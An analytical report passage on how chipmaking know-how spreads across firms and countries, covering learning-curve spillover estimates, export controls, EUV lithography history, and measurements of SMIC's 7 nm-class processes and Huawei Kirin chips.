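Patents give a broader picture than individual cases. Each patent cites earlier ones, so researchers can follow an idea from one company to another. Patents that cite important chip inventions tend to come from the same region as those inventions in only a few parts of the United States, most clearly Silicon Valley. Patent holders' moves between local firms help explain this pattern, because their knowledge stays in the region when they change jobs.

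Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-hiring*, asked whether knowledge also follows engineers abroad. They studied the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to firms in other countries, and found that international moves transferred knowledge about as well as domestic ones. Transfer was more likely when the hiring firm relied less on its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was very different from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core areas. A young foundry with few established habits fits the first two conditions better than an experienced chipmaker, so latecomers may well gain the most from hiring.

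Knowledge also flows back to the firm that loses the engineer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot* found that semiconductor firms were more likely to cite a competitor's patents after losing employees to it, presumably because former colleagues stay in touch. All of these studies are limited because chipmakers keep many of their most useful settings secret rather than patenting them. A citation shows that someone knew about an invention, but not that they could run a fab at a good yield.

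### Learning from production

Chipmakers' costs fall as they produce more, mainly because yields rise. Economists often describe this with a learning curve:

$$c(Q) = c_1 \cdot Q^{-b}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of units the maker has produced so far, $c_1$ is the cost of the first unit, and $b$ sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of $Q$ multiplies unit cost by $2^{-b}$. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, then $2^{-b} = 0.8$, so $b \approx 0.32$. The percentage fall per doubling is called the learning rate.

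A latecomer may also learn from what others have made. A simple way to include this is to replace $Q$ with effective experience:

$$E = Q_{\text{own}} + s \cdot Q_{\text{others}}$$

The weight $s$ is the value of a unit made elsewhere compared with one made in-house. Take a made-up case in which the leader has produced a million wafers and the entrant 10,000. Count output in thousands of wafers, and suppose that a wafer costs \$10,000 when experience is one thousand. The leader's cost is then $10{,}000 \times 1000^{-0.32}$, or about \$1,080 per wafer. The entrant's cost depends heavily on $s$:

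| Weight on the leader's output ($s$) | Entrant's effective experience (thousand wafers) | Entrant's cost per wafer | Excess over leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | \$4,770 | 340% |
| 0.14 | 150 | \$1,990 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 310 | \$1,580 | 46% |

Without spillovers, the entrant would have to make another 300,000 wafers to get its cost down to \$1,580. At 3,000 wafers a month, the capacity of SMIC's 14 nm line in 2019, that would take more than eight years. Spillovers can therefore matter far more to a newcomer than its own early production. The formula probably overstates their effect, because it implies that with $s = 0.3$ the entrant could make its first wafer for about \$1,590, which is implausible for a new line.

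The two non-zero weights are close to estimates from real data. The larger one comes from Irwin and Klenow, who studied DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. They had quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip, and the average price of each generation. They had no data on any company's costs, so they inferred them. If rival makers of identical chips each choose how much to sell, a company's market share reveals its cost:

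$$p\left(1 - \frac{\text{share}}{1.8}\right) = c^*$$

Irwin and Klenow took the 1.8, which measures how strongly demand responds to price, from earlier studies. For a company with 18% of the market, $c^*$ would be 90% of the price. $c^*$ is the cost of making a chip today minus the future savings from the experience of making it. It can therefore make sense for a company to sell below its current cost early on.

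The learning rate averaged 20%. A company learned about 0.3 times as much from a unit of another firm's output as from a unit of its own, whether the other firm was in the same country or abroad. But the rest of the world had typically produced more than three times as much as any one company, so a company learned more in total from others' output than from its own. Japanese firms did not learn noticeably faster than others, contrary to popular belief at the time.

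Some of these estimates depend heavily on the model used. Irwin and Klenow's preferred model estimated spillovers so imprecisely that they switched to a simpler one, which they acknowledge may overstate spillovers. When they allowed costs to fall steadily over time for reasons other than learning, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip dropped from 18% to 1%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* later found smaller learning effects in the DRAM industry after accounting for each firm making several products.

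Goldberg and colleagues looked for the same effects in foundries. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which companies that design chips but own no fabs reported what they paid for wafers. The survey gives each foundry's country but not its name, so they modeled each country as a single supplier. Like Irwin and Klenow, they inferred costs from prices.

The estimated learning rate depended heavily on which output they counted. It was 4.5% when they counted only a foundry's own output at the same node. Adding its output at other nodes raised the rate to 12.4%, and adding other countries' output at the same node raised it to 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 28%. In the last estimate, a unit of foreign output counted as much as 0.14 units of the foundry's own, roughly half of Irwin and Klenow's figure. Again, the rest of the world had produced so much that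 its total contribution was probably larger than the foundry's own.

Most of this result comes from the prices at which latecomers entered. At 90 nm, Taiwanese and Japanese prices started high and fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then declined slowly. In a model that counts only China's own output, China appears to have learned hardly anything, while a model with spillovers implies that it had already learned a lot from others before it started. Followers from other countries show the same pattern at the next group of nodes.

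A low entry price may have other causes. Goldberg and colleagues control for wages and constant differences between countries, but they can't rule out heavier subsidies in the first years of production. SMIC's later losses at 28 nm make this a serious concern. Some of what looks like learning could be a willingness to lose money. The estimate also depends on the data and the model. An earlier analysis by the same economists, with data only up to 2015, put the full learning rate at about 8%.

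Both papers find that a company learns more from making an extra unit itself than from another company making one, and that a useful amount of knowledge crosses borders. Their results differ on whether experience carries over from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful effect in only two of the seven memory generations they could test. Goldberg and colleagues found that a unit made at another node counted as 0.18 of a unit made at the same node, slightly more than a foreign unit did. Foundries may differ from memory makers here because a foundry runs many processes side by side.

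Neither paper identifies how the knowledge spread. The spillovers could come from better machines, licences, hired engineers or customers who take their designs from one foundry to another. Irwin and Klenow checked whether joint-venture partners learned more from each other than from other firms and found no clear difference, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Their data end in 1992 and the foundry data in 2019, before the current controls on China. Goldberg and colleagues stress that companies choose whether to share what they know. Spillovers may therefore change once governments forbid some of that sharing.

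### Which channels export controls reach

Machines are easier for governments to restrict than know-how or engineers because they are large, few companies make them, and they need spare parts and servicing for years after the sale. A government that withholds a machine also withholds the recipes and field engineers that come with it. The American rules of October 2022 went further and required US citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. Withholding machines works only as long as Chinese toolmakers can't supply replacements.

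Controls can also stop new licences and joint research, because the American rules cover technical information as well as goods. But they can't take back what a company already has. SMIC's engineers can still build on what the company learned from IBM and imec.

Engineers are much harder to control. American rules don't apply to Taiwanese or South Korean engineers without an American passport or residence permit. Taiwan can prosecute people who take protected secrets, as it did in the Tokyo Electron case, but a chipmaker can gain a lot from someone who brings only experience and good judgement. Liang was free to work for Samsung again from 2016. Chinese engineers who trained at foreign-owned fabs inside China can take their skills to a Chinese chipmaker without moving abroad.

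Export rules can't stop a fab from learning on machines it already owns, although a shortage of new machines and parts can limit how much it produces. Controls may even help a fab learn. Huawei would probably have kept buying its best chips from TSMC if it could, and its orders now give SMIC practice at advanced nodes that SMIC would otherwise have struggled to get. A frontier-only chokepoint would also not restrict SMIC's large output at 28 nm and above. If Goldberg and colleagues are right that experience carries over between nodes, that output makes SMIC's more advanced chips somewhat cheaper to produce.

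## What slows the spread, and is it slowing further?

Between 180 nm and 14 nm, SMIC stayed within about five years of the first maker. Newer nodes have spread much less. Eight years after 7 nm chips entered production, only four companies make them, and only three have gone further. Part of the reason is that most chipmakers that stopped around 14 nm didn't expect to earn back the cost of continuing, though cost is a weak barrier to a government willing to make losses. The other part is EUV lithography, which is a much stronger barrier because a fab needs EUV machines to make 5 nm chips at a reasonable cost and only ASML sells them.

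### How many companies make each node

WikiChip lists the companies that have made logic chips at each node. The table below uses its counts for nodes down to 45 nm and updates the counts for newer nodes to late 2026.

| Node | First production | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1998–99 | 27 |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 14 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 |
| 45/40 nm | 2007 | 10 |
| 32/28 nm | 2009–11 | At least 7 |
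| 16/14 nm | 2014 | 6 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 4 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 3 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3 |

The six companies that make chips at 14 nm are Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*, GlobalFoundries now stops at 12 nm, a refinement of its 14 nm process, and UMC makes only small volumes at 14 nm. Intel, Samsung, TSMC and SMIC make chips at 7 nm, and only the first three make them at 5 nm and below.

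The counts for the oldest nodes are rough. Renesas grew out of the chip businesses of Hitachi and Mitsubishi, but WikiChip lists all three separately. It also leaves out some foundries that make 180 nm chips, such as Tower and X-Fab. These errors could shift the count by several companies, but they're too small to explain a fall from 27 to three.

Newer nodes have also had less time to spread, so comparing nodes at the same age is fairer. The 14 nm node had six makers within five years. The 7 nm node has four after eight years, and 5 nm has three after six. All three companies at 5 nm were already making chips at 180 nm, so no newcomer has reached the leading edge since then.

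### Companies that couldn't follow and companies that chose not to

A chipmaker can drop out because its engineers can't get the next process to work, or because its owners don't think it will be profitable. A government can fix a bad business case with money more easily than it can fix an engineering problem.

GlobalFoundries is the clearest example of a company that stopped for business reasons. In August 2018 it put its 7 nm programme on hold indefinitely, saying that fewer customers were designing chips for the most advanced nodes (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Its technology chief, Gary Patton, denied that technical problems caused the decision (Shilov and Cutress, 2018). The company had expected to finalise its first customers' 7 nm designs within months.

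GlobalFoundries had one leading-edge fab, with a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month, and 14 nm work already filled it. Shilov and Cutress estimated that expanding the fab and developing another node or two would cost a further $10–15 billion. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state fund that owned the company, had spent more than $20 billion on it in ten years and wanted a profit. The company couldn't offer 7 nm and stop there, because customers want to know that a foundry will have a next node before they commit to the current one. It had already installed EUV machines, but Patton, its CTO, said in Moore's *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”* that it might well sell them.

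Patton had an obvious interest in blaming the market, and there were signs of technical delay. In 2016 GlobalFoundries had planned to start early production at the beginning of 2018, but by August 2018 it hadn't finalised any customer's design. AMD, its most important customer, had already designed its first 7 nm product for TSMC. GlobalFoundries could probably have made 7 nm chips, but late and at a loss.

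Wong and Plummer say that UMC also chose not to compete at the leading edge. UMC is now developing a 12 nm process with Intel and plans to start mass production in 2027, 13 years after the first 14 nm chips.

Intel's delays show that the engineering can be an obstacle too. Its 14 nm process was one year late and its 10 nm process three years late. In 2023 Wong and Plummer expected its 7 nm process to be at least two years late, and judged that Intel's three-year lead over its competitors had become a three-year lag. Intel had plenty of money, decades of experience and access to every tool on the market, so a newcomer should expect at least as much trouble.

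### Why newcomers need large sales

Paolo Gargini, who led the industry's technology roadmap, told Communications of the ACM that a company probably needs at least $30 billion in annual revenue to stay at the leading edge. GlobalFoundries had about $6.2 billion in 2017.

A made-up example shows why size matters. Suppose that a node costs $5 billion to develop and that a foundry sells it for five years. If the foundry makes 180,000 wafers a month, development adds about $460 to the cost of each wafer. At 60,000 wafers a month, it adds about $1,400. For a foundry that can spare only 15,000 wafers a month for the new node, it adds more than $5,500.

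A new fab adds a lot of capacity at once, while demand usually grows gradually. As Wong and Plummer point out, a new fab almost guarantees a period of overcapacity. An entrant can therefore help push down the prices it was counting on to repay its investment.

Customers don't want to place large orders until a process has a good yield, but a foundry needs large orders to improve its yield. TSMC can start a new node with established customers, while a newcomer has to persuade someone to take the risk.

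Japan is now testing whether a government can overcome these problems. WikiChip's list shows no Japanese company below 40 nm, but Rapidus, founded in 2022 with state support, is trying to go straight to 2 nm using technology from IBM. It has been running a pilot line since April 2025. By July 2026 it had a working EUV machine and a 2 nm prototype but no customer committed to buying in volume, according to James's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). In November 2026, Shilov wrote in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company had working transistors but was having trouble combining them into SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, which AI chips need.

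Rapidus told EconoTimes in November that it still planned to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). In December Nikkei Asia reported that only standard chips would arrive then, and that high-end AI chips would follow in fiscal 2028 or later, according to Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026). If Rapidus meets its target for standard chips, its lag will be only two or three years, about as short as SMIC's at 130 nm. That would be good evidence that a rich country with access to every tool can still catch up quickly. The memory problems and the missing customers are reasons to doubt that Rapidus will meet the target.

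### How one company came to supply EUV

EUV took almost four decades to get from the laboratory to products on sale. In 1981, American researchers began studying whether EUV light, then called soft X-rays, could form images, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at Japan's NTT, presented early results in 1986 to an audience that didn't believe him. That year, reviewers for the US government rejected a proposal from Bell Labs, partly because they thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nm.

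In the mid-1990s the US Department of Energy cut its funding for EUV research. Intel then led a group of companies, EUV LLC, that committed $250 million in 1997 to keep the work going at three national laboratories. That year a Sematech task force ranked EUV only fourth among the possible successors to DUV, behind two methods that used beams of electrons or ions and one that used X-rays.

The physics made EUV difficult. Air and glass absorb light at 13.5 nm, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. It hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that emits EUV light. For years, this source was too weak for a factory, because ASML needed about 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour.

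In ASML's own timeline, given in *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), the company started its EUV programme in 1997, shipped prototypes in 2006 and delivered its first production machine in 2013. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. ASML's technology head, Jos Benschop, had once predicted volume production in 2006, 13 years too early. By 2014 the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV, according to estimates in Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*.

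ASML became the only maker of EUV machines partly because of politics. In the mid-1990s the leading lithography companies were Nikon and Canon, but the US government kept them out of EUV LLC because it feared Japanese competition. It let ASML join in 1999 in return for promises to build a factory in the United States and buy 55% of its components there, though Hacker says nobody enforced the promise about components. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American lithography company, and in 2012 it raised billions from Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

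Its Japanese competitors also made worse bets. Canon invested heavily in X-ray lithography and Nikon in electron beams before concentrating on EUV. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, although Nikon had announced in 2007 that it would ship its first two machines to customers. A former head of EUV LLC later wrote that excluding Japanese suppliers had prevented a competitive market.

This history suggests that a second company could have built EUV machines. Building them now would be a poor commercial investment, because very few chipmakers buy them and ASML already has those customers. A state that can't buy from ASML has a much better reason to try to build them.

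### Why EUV differs from earlier changes of tool

Earlier generations of lithography shortened the wavelength of light in fairly small steps, from 436 nm to 365, 248 and then 193 nm. Each step cut it by 16% to 32%. The move from 193 to 13.5 nm cut it by 93%, and engineers had to replace the lenses and the light source and develop new masks and photoresists.

Several companies also sold the earlier machines, so a foundry entering at 90 or 28 nm could choose between suppliers in different countries and often buy used machines. A foundry that wants EUV machines can buy them only from ASML, and only if the Dutch government allows the sale. The short lags between 180 and 14 nm are therefore a poor guide to the lags at nodes that need EUV.

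Copying an EUV machine would mean copying much of its supply chain. ASML makes only about 15% of the machine itself. About 5,000 suppliers provide the rest, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The mirrors are so smooth that, according to Hacker, one enlarged to the size of Germany would have bumps only millimetres high. Some of this work depends on skills that nobody has written down. An ASML engineer once told the founder of SMEE, the Chinese toolmaker, that SMEE couldn't reproduce ASML's machines even with the blueprints. The engineer had an interest in saying so, but Wong and Plummer also write that companies learn process development over time and sustain it through tacit knowledge.

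A fab can make 7 nm chips without EUV, but ASML estimates that this takes 34 lithography steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV. TSMC started its 7 nm production with DUV, and GlobalFoundries planned to do the same. At 5 nm, Hacker says that a fab without EUV might need as many as 100 steps. Lack of EUV therefore makes each node more expensive than the last, but doesn't stop a determined maker at a particular node. This helps explain why SMIC has reached 7 nm but has not yet matched the leaders' 5 nm processes.

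### Russia and India as late entrants

Russia and India have both found it hard to master 90 nm, which suggests that old nodes do not become available to every state that wants them.

Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker, opened a 90 nm line in 2012 using technology from the European company STMicroelectronics. That was nine years after the first 90 nm production, whereas SMIC had reached 90 nm after three years. Another Russian company, Angstrem-T, bought used 130 nm equipment from AMD and went bankrupt in 2019 without becoming a significant producer. Russia relied on TSMC for its best processors, but TSMC stopped supplying them after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

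Russia is much further behind in making its own tools. In 2025 a centre in Zelenograd, near Moscow, announced that it had completed a 350 nm lithography machine with the Belarusian company Planar. Chipmakers first reached that node in the 1990s, so the lag was about three decades. The centre planned a 130 nm machine for 2026. Even if that machine works, Russia would still need all the other tools in a fab.

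India has friendlier relations with the toolmaking countries but started later. The Tata group is building the country's first large commercial fab at Dholera in Gujarat. Tata promised 28 nm, but the fab will reportedly start with 90 nm (Hsiao, *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, 2026). In September 2026 the responsible minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the first wafer would probably come out in 2028, Hindustan Times reported. That would be 25 years after the first 90 nm chips. At the Semicon India trade show that month, Tata was still announcing partners to speed up the work, according to webindia123.

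Reports of "chip production" in India can refer to packaging and testing chips, which is far easier than making the wafers. Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026) counted five of the 12 plants in the government's programme as already producing commercially. Stan's *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (2026), for example, reported the opening of an $870 million packaging plant in July 2026.

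The 25-year figure exaggerates how hard 90 nm is, because India spent most of those years without a serious programme. It launched its current one at the end of 2021 and approved the Dholera fab in early 2024. If the fab produces its first wafer in 2028, that will be about four years after approval and six or seven after the programme began. Russia is the more worrying precedent for a state under export controls, because it had tried for longer and had a foreign licence. But its budgets were small by Chinese standards, so its failures are weak evidence of what China can do.

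### What could make chipmaking spread faster

A government that doesn't need a profit can remove the obstacle that stopped GlobalFoundries. Tom's Hardware describes SMIC's expansion as largely insulated from commercial returns. SMIC invested more than $7 billion in 2025, at least 75% of its $9.33 billion in revenue, compared with 8% for GlobalFoundries. State ownership alone isn't enough, since Mubadala also belongs to a state. The government also has to value domestic chips enough to keep paying for years.

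YMTC, which makes storage chips, and CXMT, which makes DRAM, are funded Chinese newcomers that both started in 2016. Wong and Plummer say they made better progress than China's logic chipmakers partly because memory chips follow common standards, so customers can easily replace one company's chips with another's. A newcomer in logic has a harder job because customers have to adapt their designs to each foundry's process. YMTC also adopted a new way of joining two wafers that its established competitors had mostly ignored and later considered using themselves.

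Followers also save time because they know what works. Canon, Nikon and ASML spent money on several kinds of lithography without knowing which would succeed. A new EUV programme can start with 13.5 nm light, tin droplets and two laser pulses, and can draw on decades of published papers and patents. ASML took nine years to ship a prototype and another 13 to get EUV into products. China, which reportedly already has an EUV prototype, probably won't need all 22 years. But much of those last 13 years went on making the machine powerful and reliable enough for a factory, and knowing the basic design helps less with that.

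AI could reduce the need for experienced engineers. In 2023, researchers at the American toolmaker Lam Research published the results of a contest between people and algorithms to find good settings for a simulated etching process while spending as little as possible on experiments. People did better at the start, and the algorithms did better at the final fine-tuning. Having an expert begin the search and an algorithm finish it cost half as much as using experts alone. The contest covered only one simulated step, whereas a real process has hundreds that affect each other. However, the algorithms were much less capable than today's AI systems, which might do some of the work that needed an expert in 2023.

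Chipmakers are already using AI hardware and software in production. In October 2025 Nvidia said its software had given Samsung a 20-fold speedup in computational lithography, the calculation of mask patterns that will print correctly on the wafer. The gain came largely from running the calculations on faster processors, and Nvidia was advertising its own product. Its claim is decent evidence that one part of process engineering is getting faster, but weak evidence that AI can shorten a newcomer's lag.

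The main limit is production data, because engineers still have to run wafers through real machines to find out why chips fail, and each wafer can take months to finish. TSMC has far more of this data than any newcomer and can also use AI to analyze it. AI will probably help newcomers most with work that doesn't depend on production data, such as calculating masks or designing optics, and less with raising the yield of a new fab.

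## How far has China come under export controls?

China since 2020 is the closest we have to a test of how chipmaking spreads when other governments try to stop it. In late 2025 SMIC matched the transistor density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, about five years after TSMC began using it. SMIC's lag at 14 nm, before the controls, was about the same. But SMIC still has no process as dense as TSMC's 5 nm, which is now six years old, and it makes its best chips on Dutch machines that China can't yet replace.

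Export controls on China are a test of only partial denial of chipmaking technology. China can't buy EUV machines, but according to Tom's Hardware, SMIC built its newest process with equipment from before 2022 and some domestic tools.

### Three versions of SMIC's 7 nm process

The controls hurt Huawei before they hurt SMIC. Until late 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, one of the first to use its 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner recount that Huawei then had to use 4G-only versions of Qualcomm processors in its best phones. It returned to its own designs in late 2023, when SMIC could make them.

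SMIC calls its three 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. When N+1 appeared in a bitcoin-mining chip in 2022, Abt pointed out that SMIC had worked on 7 nm for many years, and expected its capacity to be very limited. SMIC used the later two processes to make Huawei's Kirin phone processors.

| SMIC process | First known chip | Date | TSMC process | TSMC's volume production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
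| N+1 | Bitcoin miner | By mid-2022 | N7 | 2018 | About 4 years |
| N+2 | Kirin 9000s | Late 2023 | N7 | 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030 | Late 2025 | N6 | About the end of 2020 | 5 years |

These lags depend on which TSMC process SMIC is compared with. SMIC took five years to match N6, a refinement of an older node. TSMC started making N6 and 5 nm chips in the same year, 2020, so N6 was its second-best process at the time. SMIC's lag behind the 5 nm process is longer.

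Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports a claim that SMIC closely copied N7 when it developed N+2. Some of Ahmad and Wagner's measurements fit that claim poorly. The gates in N+2 are about 63 nm apart, compared with 57 nm in N6, which kept most of N7's spacings. N+2 also fits three wires into the width of two gates, an arrangement TSMC did not use in N7. SMIC could still have copied individual production steps, which are harder to see in a finished chip.

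### What the Kirin 9030 teardown measured

Ahmad and Wagner's teardown, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in June 2026, is the most detailed public account of N+3. Their team photographed the chip's layout, cut thin slices through its logic and memory, and imaged them with an electron microscope. They cut in two perpendicular directions because each direction hides half of the wiring layers. They did the same to MediaTek's Helio G99, which TSMC makes on N6 for phones that cost around $100.

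The Kirin, at about 140 mm², is a very different product from the Helio, at about 29 mm². But their densities can be compared fairly because both chips contain standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that designers tile in rows to build logic.

| Dimension | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wires | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
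| Height of a transistor fin relative to its width | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The density figure is a weighted average of two common circuits, a simple logic gate (60%) and a storage element called a flip-flop (40%). SMIC's small lead comes from its shorter cells. The gate pitches are equal, and N6's cells are 5% taller, which matches the 5% difference in density. The often-cited wire pitch of 32.5 nm helps SMIC fit its wiring into the shorter cell but doesn't increase density by itself.

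SMIC also saved space through design. Each transistor has only two fins, the thin silicon walls that carry current, which makes cells smaller but reduces the current. SMIC puts each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas in N6 it sits to the side. The gap between neighbouring cells is also narrower, as it is in N6. Engineers call this approach design-technology co-optimisation, and Ahmad and Wagner credit it with much of the gain.

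The fin shapes come from a handful of cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner treat the absolute numbers as approximate. Two laboratories may disagree about how SMIC got from N+2 to N+3. Ahmad and Wagner found that the gate pitch shrank by 9.5%, but Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports that TechInsights saw little improvement in the transistors' dimensions.

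### How DUV reaches a 32.5 nm pitch

An immersion DUV machine can't print lines that repeat more often than about every 71 nm. SMIC gets around this limit with self-aligned quadruple patterning, in which the machine prints coarse lines and later steps turn each one into four finer lines.

For wires with a 32.5 nm pitch, the fab can start with lines 130 nm apart, which are easy to print. It coats them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two strips of film for each one, so the pattern now repeats every 65 nm. Repeating the process gives 32.5 nm. The thickness of the film sets the width of the final lines, so they can be much finer than lines the light could print.

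Ahmad and Wagner inferred this method from the finished chip. The fins repeat about every 32 nm, and the patterns in both logic and memory are consistent with SMIC printing a 128 nm pitch and dividing it by four. The next two wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which are consistent with printing pitches of 76 and 80 nm, close to the machine's limit, and halving them once. A fab with EUV could print a 38 nm pitch in one exposure.

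Every division adds deposition and etching steps, and the fab needs extra masks to cut the resulting lines into useful pieces. Small errors in one step carry into the next. The lowest wires in the Kirin 9030 alternate in width between 21.5 and 24 nm, and their trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. N6 doesn't need quadruple patterning for its wires. It is safe to conclude that the extra steps make SMIC's process more expensive than N6, but a teardown can't show what SMIC pays for them, so any exact figure would be a guess.

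SMIC could go further along this route. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+4 process with a gate pitch of 54 nm and cells 198 nm high, which would give about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, matching TSMC's 5 nm process. N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning on more layers, and they expect the move to it to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, which took two years. N+4 is therefore unlikely before late 2027, at least seven years after TSMC's 5 nm.

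### Separate lags for density, energy, volume and yield

A process can catch up on one measure and stay far behind on another. The table compares Chinese-made chips with the closest TSMC-made chips.

| Measure | Chinese result | TSMC-made counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of N6 | N+3, late 2025 | About the end of 2020 | 5 years |
| Density of 5 nm | Not reached by late 2026 | 2020 | More than 6 years |
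| Energy efficiency of the fastest core | Kirin 9030, still behind in late 2025 | Apple M1, 2020 | More than 5 years |
| Energy efficiency with all cores running | Kirin 9050 Pro, September 2026 | MediaTek Dimensity 9400, 2024 | About 2 years |
| Enough chips for a flagship phone | N+2, 2023 | N7, 2018 | 5 years |
| Yield | No public figure | – | Unknown |

The most striking gap is in efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner found that the fastest core of Apple's M1, from 2020, did 57% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core at about the same power. One of Apple's recent low-power cores did 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient. The gap comes partly from Apple's better designs and partly from TSMC's newer processes. To separate the two, someone would have to make the same design on both N+3 and N6.

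Huawei has since narrowed part of the gap without a new process node. Its Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026, stacks two chips and bonds their wiring together, which saves energy by shortening the wires between them. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a lab's reconstruction in which an N+3 chip holds most of the computing circuits and an N+2 chip holds most of the cache, although neither company has confirmed the nodes.

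Tests by the Chinese channel Geekerwan found that the Kirin 9050's processor cores used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same clock speed, according to 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026). With all cores running, the chip was almost as efficient as the Dimensity 9400. A single core scored only 1,813 points in a standard benchmark, compared with 3,421 for Apple's A19 Pro. The benchmark kept the Huawei chip below its full speed, but the testers estimated the shortfall at only 10–15%.

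Outsiders don't know how many 7 nm-class wafers SMIC makes, but it has made chips for Huawei's flagship phones since 2023. Ahmad and Wagner also write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, because the government told it to. The government may have done this because SMIC alone can't meet demand, or because officials don't want to depend on one company. Hua Hong may become the fifth company to make 7 nm chips.

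Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows the yield either, and a phone chip can hide a serious problem. In the simplest model, defects land at random and one defect ruins a chip. The yield is then

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area and $A$ is the area of the chip. An AI chip of 800 mm² is 5.7 times the size of the Kirin 9030, so its yield is the phone chip's yield raised to the power of 5.7:

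| Yield of a 140 mm² phone chip | Yield of an 800 mm² AI chip |
|---|---|
| 90% | 55% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 50% | 2% |

Designers can reduce these losses by switching off faulty cores or joining smaller chips together. Still, the model explains why TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts N+3 as good enough for phones but forecasts low yields on large AI chips. The forecast is based on the process's complexity, not on measured yields.

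Headlines usually rely on one measure. *New Kirin SoC In The Mate 90 Said To Match TSMC’s 3nm* (Sohail, 2026) reported on the chip's expected density before it went on sale. Huawei's figures, given in *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (快科技, 2026), are 155 million transistors per square millimetre before stacking and 238 million after. The stacked figure is close to that of TSMC's first 3 nm process, but it counts the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of one. If the two layers are the same size, each square millimetre of silicon holds about 119 million transistors on average, fewer than before stacking. Stacking saves room in a phone and shortens wires, but it uses more silicon from a foundry that may already be short of it.

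Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's counting method to an AMD accelerator that combines TSMC's 2 and 3 nm processes. They got 460 million for 2026, while Huawei aims for 295 million in 2031.

Even specialists can give very different impressions of China's lag. In December 2025 TechInsights wrote that N+3 was far less dense than commercial 5 nm. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". The investment firm Bernstein compared finished phone chips and put Huawei three years behind Apple, down from four. That may be a fair measure for phone buyers, but it is little help in estimating how many AI chips SMIC could make.

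### Replacing foreign DUV machines

SMIC's progress shows what its engineers can do with foreign machines. China is much further behind in making the machines itself.

Potkin first reported that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology is the state-owned company making China's first immersion DUV machines. It was founded in 2023 and has absorbed teams from the toolmaker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 a year.

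The Chinese machine reportedly prints features for 28 nm chips in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. When the news came out in July, Aishengna had not published the machine's speed or its overlay, which is how accurately it lines up layers. ASML's best immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. SMIC has been testing a machine from Yuliangsheng since September 2025. The Financial Times compared that machine with an ASML model from 2008, which suggests a lag of about 17 years.

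Even a small number of Chinese immersion machines could matter to ASML, because if they work well, China doesn't need 130 a year to keep making advanced chips. By ASML's count, a 7 nm chip made without EUV needs 34 lithography steps. Even if every step needed an immersion machine, 25 Chinese machines running half of the time at half the speed of ASML's could process over 40,000 wafers a month. SMIC's 14 nm line could handle 3,000 a month in 2019.

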